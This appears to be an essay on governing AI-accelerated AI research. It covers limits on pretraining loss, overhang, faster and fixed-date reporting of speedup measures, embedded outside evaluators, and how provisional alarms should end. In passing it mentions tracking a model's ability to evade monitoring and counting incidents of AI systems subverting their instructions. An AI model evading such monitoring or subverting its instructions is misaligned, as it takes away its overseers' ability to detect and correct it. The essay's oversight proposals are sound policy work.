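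Larsen and colleagues worry more about *overhang*, meaning progress that builds up unused. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms while a limit held, and a company that broke the limit or waited for it to end could catch up quickly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also mentions that labs could use the wait to look for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because an overhang does net harm only if the later burst outweighs the time gained. They would prefer a version that also restricts work on pretraining algorithms, and note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a lab has complied.

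A limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if a result for open-weight models carried over to the leading labs. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. At that rate, fourteen months at a multiple of 2 would contain about 15 months of progress at the old pace instead of 28. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, and labs would put more effort into everything else if pretraining were closed off.

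Loss is at least a better candidate than computing power, which legislators have often used. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining were becoming less effective as companies turned to reasoning models. Since then, algorithms have improved so much that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that applies only above that threshold, as California's 2025 law on frontier AI does, would apparently not cover them.

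Pretraining has become important again, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reads the company's data as showing that GPT-5.2 was hardly better pretrained than GPT-4, a model nearly three years older, but that pretraining then improved hugely by GPT-6.2. A limit on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2 and caught a good deal of it after that. Such a limit therefore makes sense as one of several, as Pachocki suggests when he refers to "other measurements".

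Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is slow to measure, which is the problem loss was supposed to avoid. He also thinks the measures could work with a proposal by Dario Amodei, under which a lab would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research. A waiting period does not require anyone to date an acceleration, and it slows the feedback loop directly. If a lab finished a new model every two months, a 60-day wait would keep its researchers one model behind. The weakness is again an overhang, since the lab could stop waiting and use the stronger model at any time.

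Anthropic may already have acted this way. Faisal reports that in late November it delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement, although it had not declared that it had crossed its own threshold.

### Publishing the evidence sooner

Suppose a lab publishes a measure every *R* months, and each report takes *P* months to prepare. A change that becomes visible inside the lab then reaches the public after *R*/2 + *P* months on average and *R* + *P* months at worst. With reports every six months and one month of preparation, the delay is four months on average and seven at worst. Monthly reports with two weeks of preparation would cut it to one month on average and one and a half at worst. If progress were running at twice the old pace, the 5.5 months saved in the worst case would equal 11 months of progress at the old pace.

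Fixed reporting dates matter as well as frequent ones. US statistical agencies announce the release dates of their main figures long in advance, so officials can't hold back a bad jobs report until a better month. Similarly, a lab that has to publish its estimated progress multiple on the first of every month can't wait for another quarter of data before reporting.

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published measures of how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also described its methods so that other labs could produce the same figures. Anthropic called computing power one of the easiest inputs to verify. The share of research that AI leads is harder to check, because Claude does the rating. The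 figures are most useful when published regularly, because a single set can't show a change of pace.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for measures that are too sensitive to publish, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with how companies use their computing power, how much they spend on it compared with staff, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions. Totals protect trade secrets, but a government that saw only METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers could have missed a near-doubling at Anthropic.

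Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, monitor the published measures and report incidents. They could also remove much of the four months that procedure took in 2026.

But evaluators still need the company's permission to publish. METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings relied on it, but could not publish the redacted evidence. An agreement could exempt one item from redaction in advance, such as the evaluators' current probability that the company has crossed its threshold. Competitors would learn almost nothing about training methods from that probability.

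### Ending an alarm

A provisional alarm needs a way to end, or it will become a permanent rule that nobody ever justified. It can lapse on a fixed date unless the declaring body renews it, or stay in force until the body withdraws it. When the evidence is unclear, the first option favours the company and the second favours caution.

A lapse date has to leave enough time for the evidence to arrive. In the earlier example, with a new model every two months, ruling out a doubling takes as long as confirming one, about eight months from the start of the supposed new trend. If a body raised the alarm after four months and let it lapse three months later, the alarm would probably end before anyone could tell whether it was justified. A six-month alarm, reviewed after each new model, would fit that case better.

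Separate thresholds for starting and ending an alarm would stop it from repeatedly switching on and off. Public estimates of Anthropic's speedup rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks, and the next could easily be 2.1 or 1.8. An alarm that started at 2 and ended only below 1.5 would stay on through dips that small. The extended-benefits programme has a cruder version of this, keeping benefits on for at least 13 weeks once they start.

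When a body withdraws an alarm, it should say whether it misread the data or the data changed. If a body had announced Anthropic's 4.28-fold speedup in April 2026, a correction explaining that the figure rested almost entirely on two models would have taught people how far to trust later estimates of this kind.

A settled date is useful even if it comes years late. Hurricane Andrew's reclassification changed the record of the most severe US landfalls, which insurers and engineers use to estimate how often to expect another. For AI, a settled crossing date would give anyone the first case for testing a detection rule. People could check which early signs had changed in time, whether staff survey estimates were too high, and how long the company took to act. The date would also help set the baseline for higher thresholds, such as OpenAI's fivefold one.

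### Whether false alarms use up credibility

The usual objection to acting early is that people stop listening after a few false alarms. Evidence from weather warnings is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher share of false warnings. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) surveyed people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether they evacuated. The results may differ because people have days to follow a hurricane forecast and can see why a warning turned out to be wrong, but only minutes to respond to a tornado warning.

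AI alarms would be more like hurricane warnings in that respect, since the evidence builds up over months. But people on the Gulf coast live through many hurricane warnings and learn roughly how often a storm hits. Nobody has a similar record of AI alarms, so a mistake in the first one would strongly affect how people judge later ones.

A body that announces a crossing can turn out to be plainly wrong, but one that announces a 40% chance can be judged only over many such statements, because it expects no crossing more often than not. The Hurricane Center issues a *watch* when hurricane conditions are possible and a *warning* when it expects them. AI milestones have no such vocabulary, and qualifications are easily lost in the news. METR gave a wide interval around its estimate for Anthropic, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*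 (2026) reported in its summary that the company was working "around twice as quickly" as a year before. Different words for possible and probable crossings would be more likely to survive in a headline than an interval.

The objection is strongest against alarms that trigger expensive and irreversible measures, such as Sahm's payments or a long halt to training. A few false alarms of this kind could turn companies and governments against the whole system. The objection is much weaker against an alarm that brings in outside reviewers for six months. If the reviewers find that progress had not doubled, the company has lost some staff time and the public has a better estimate of the rate of progress.
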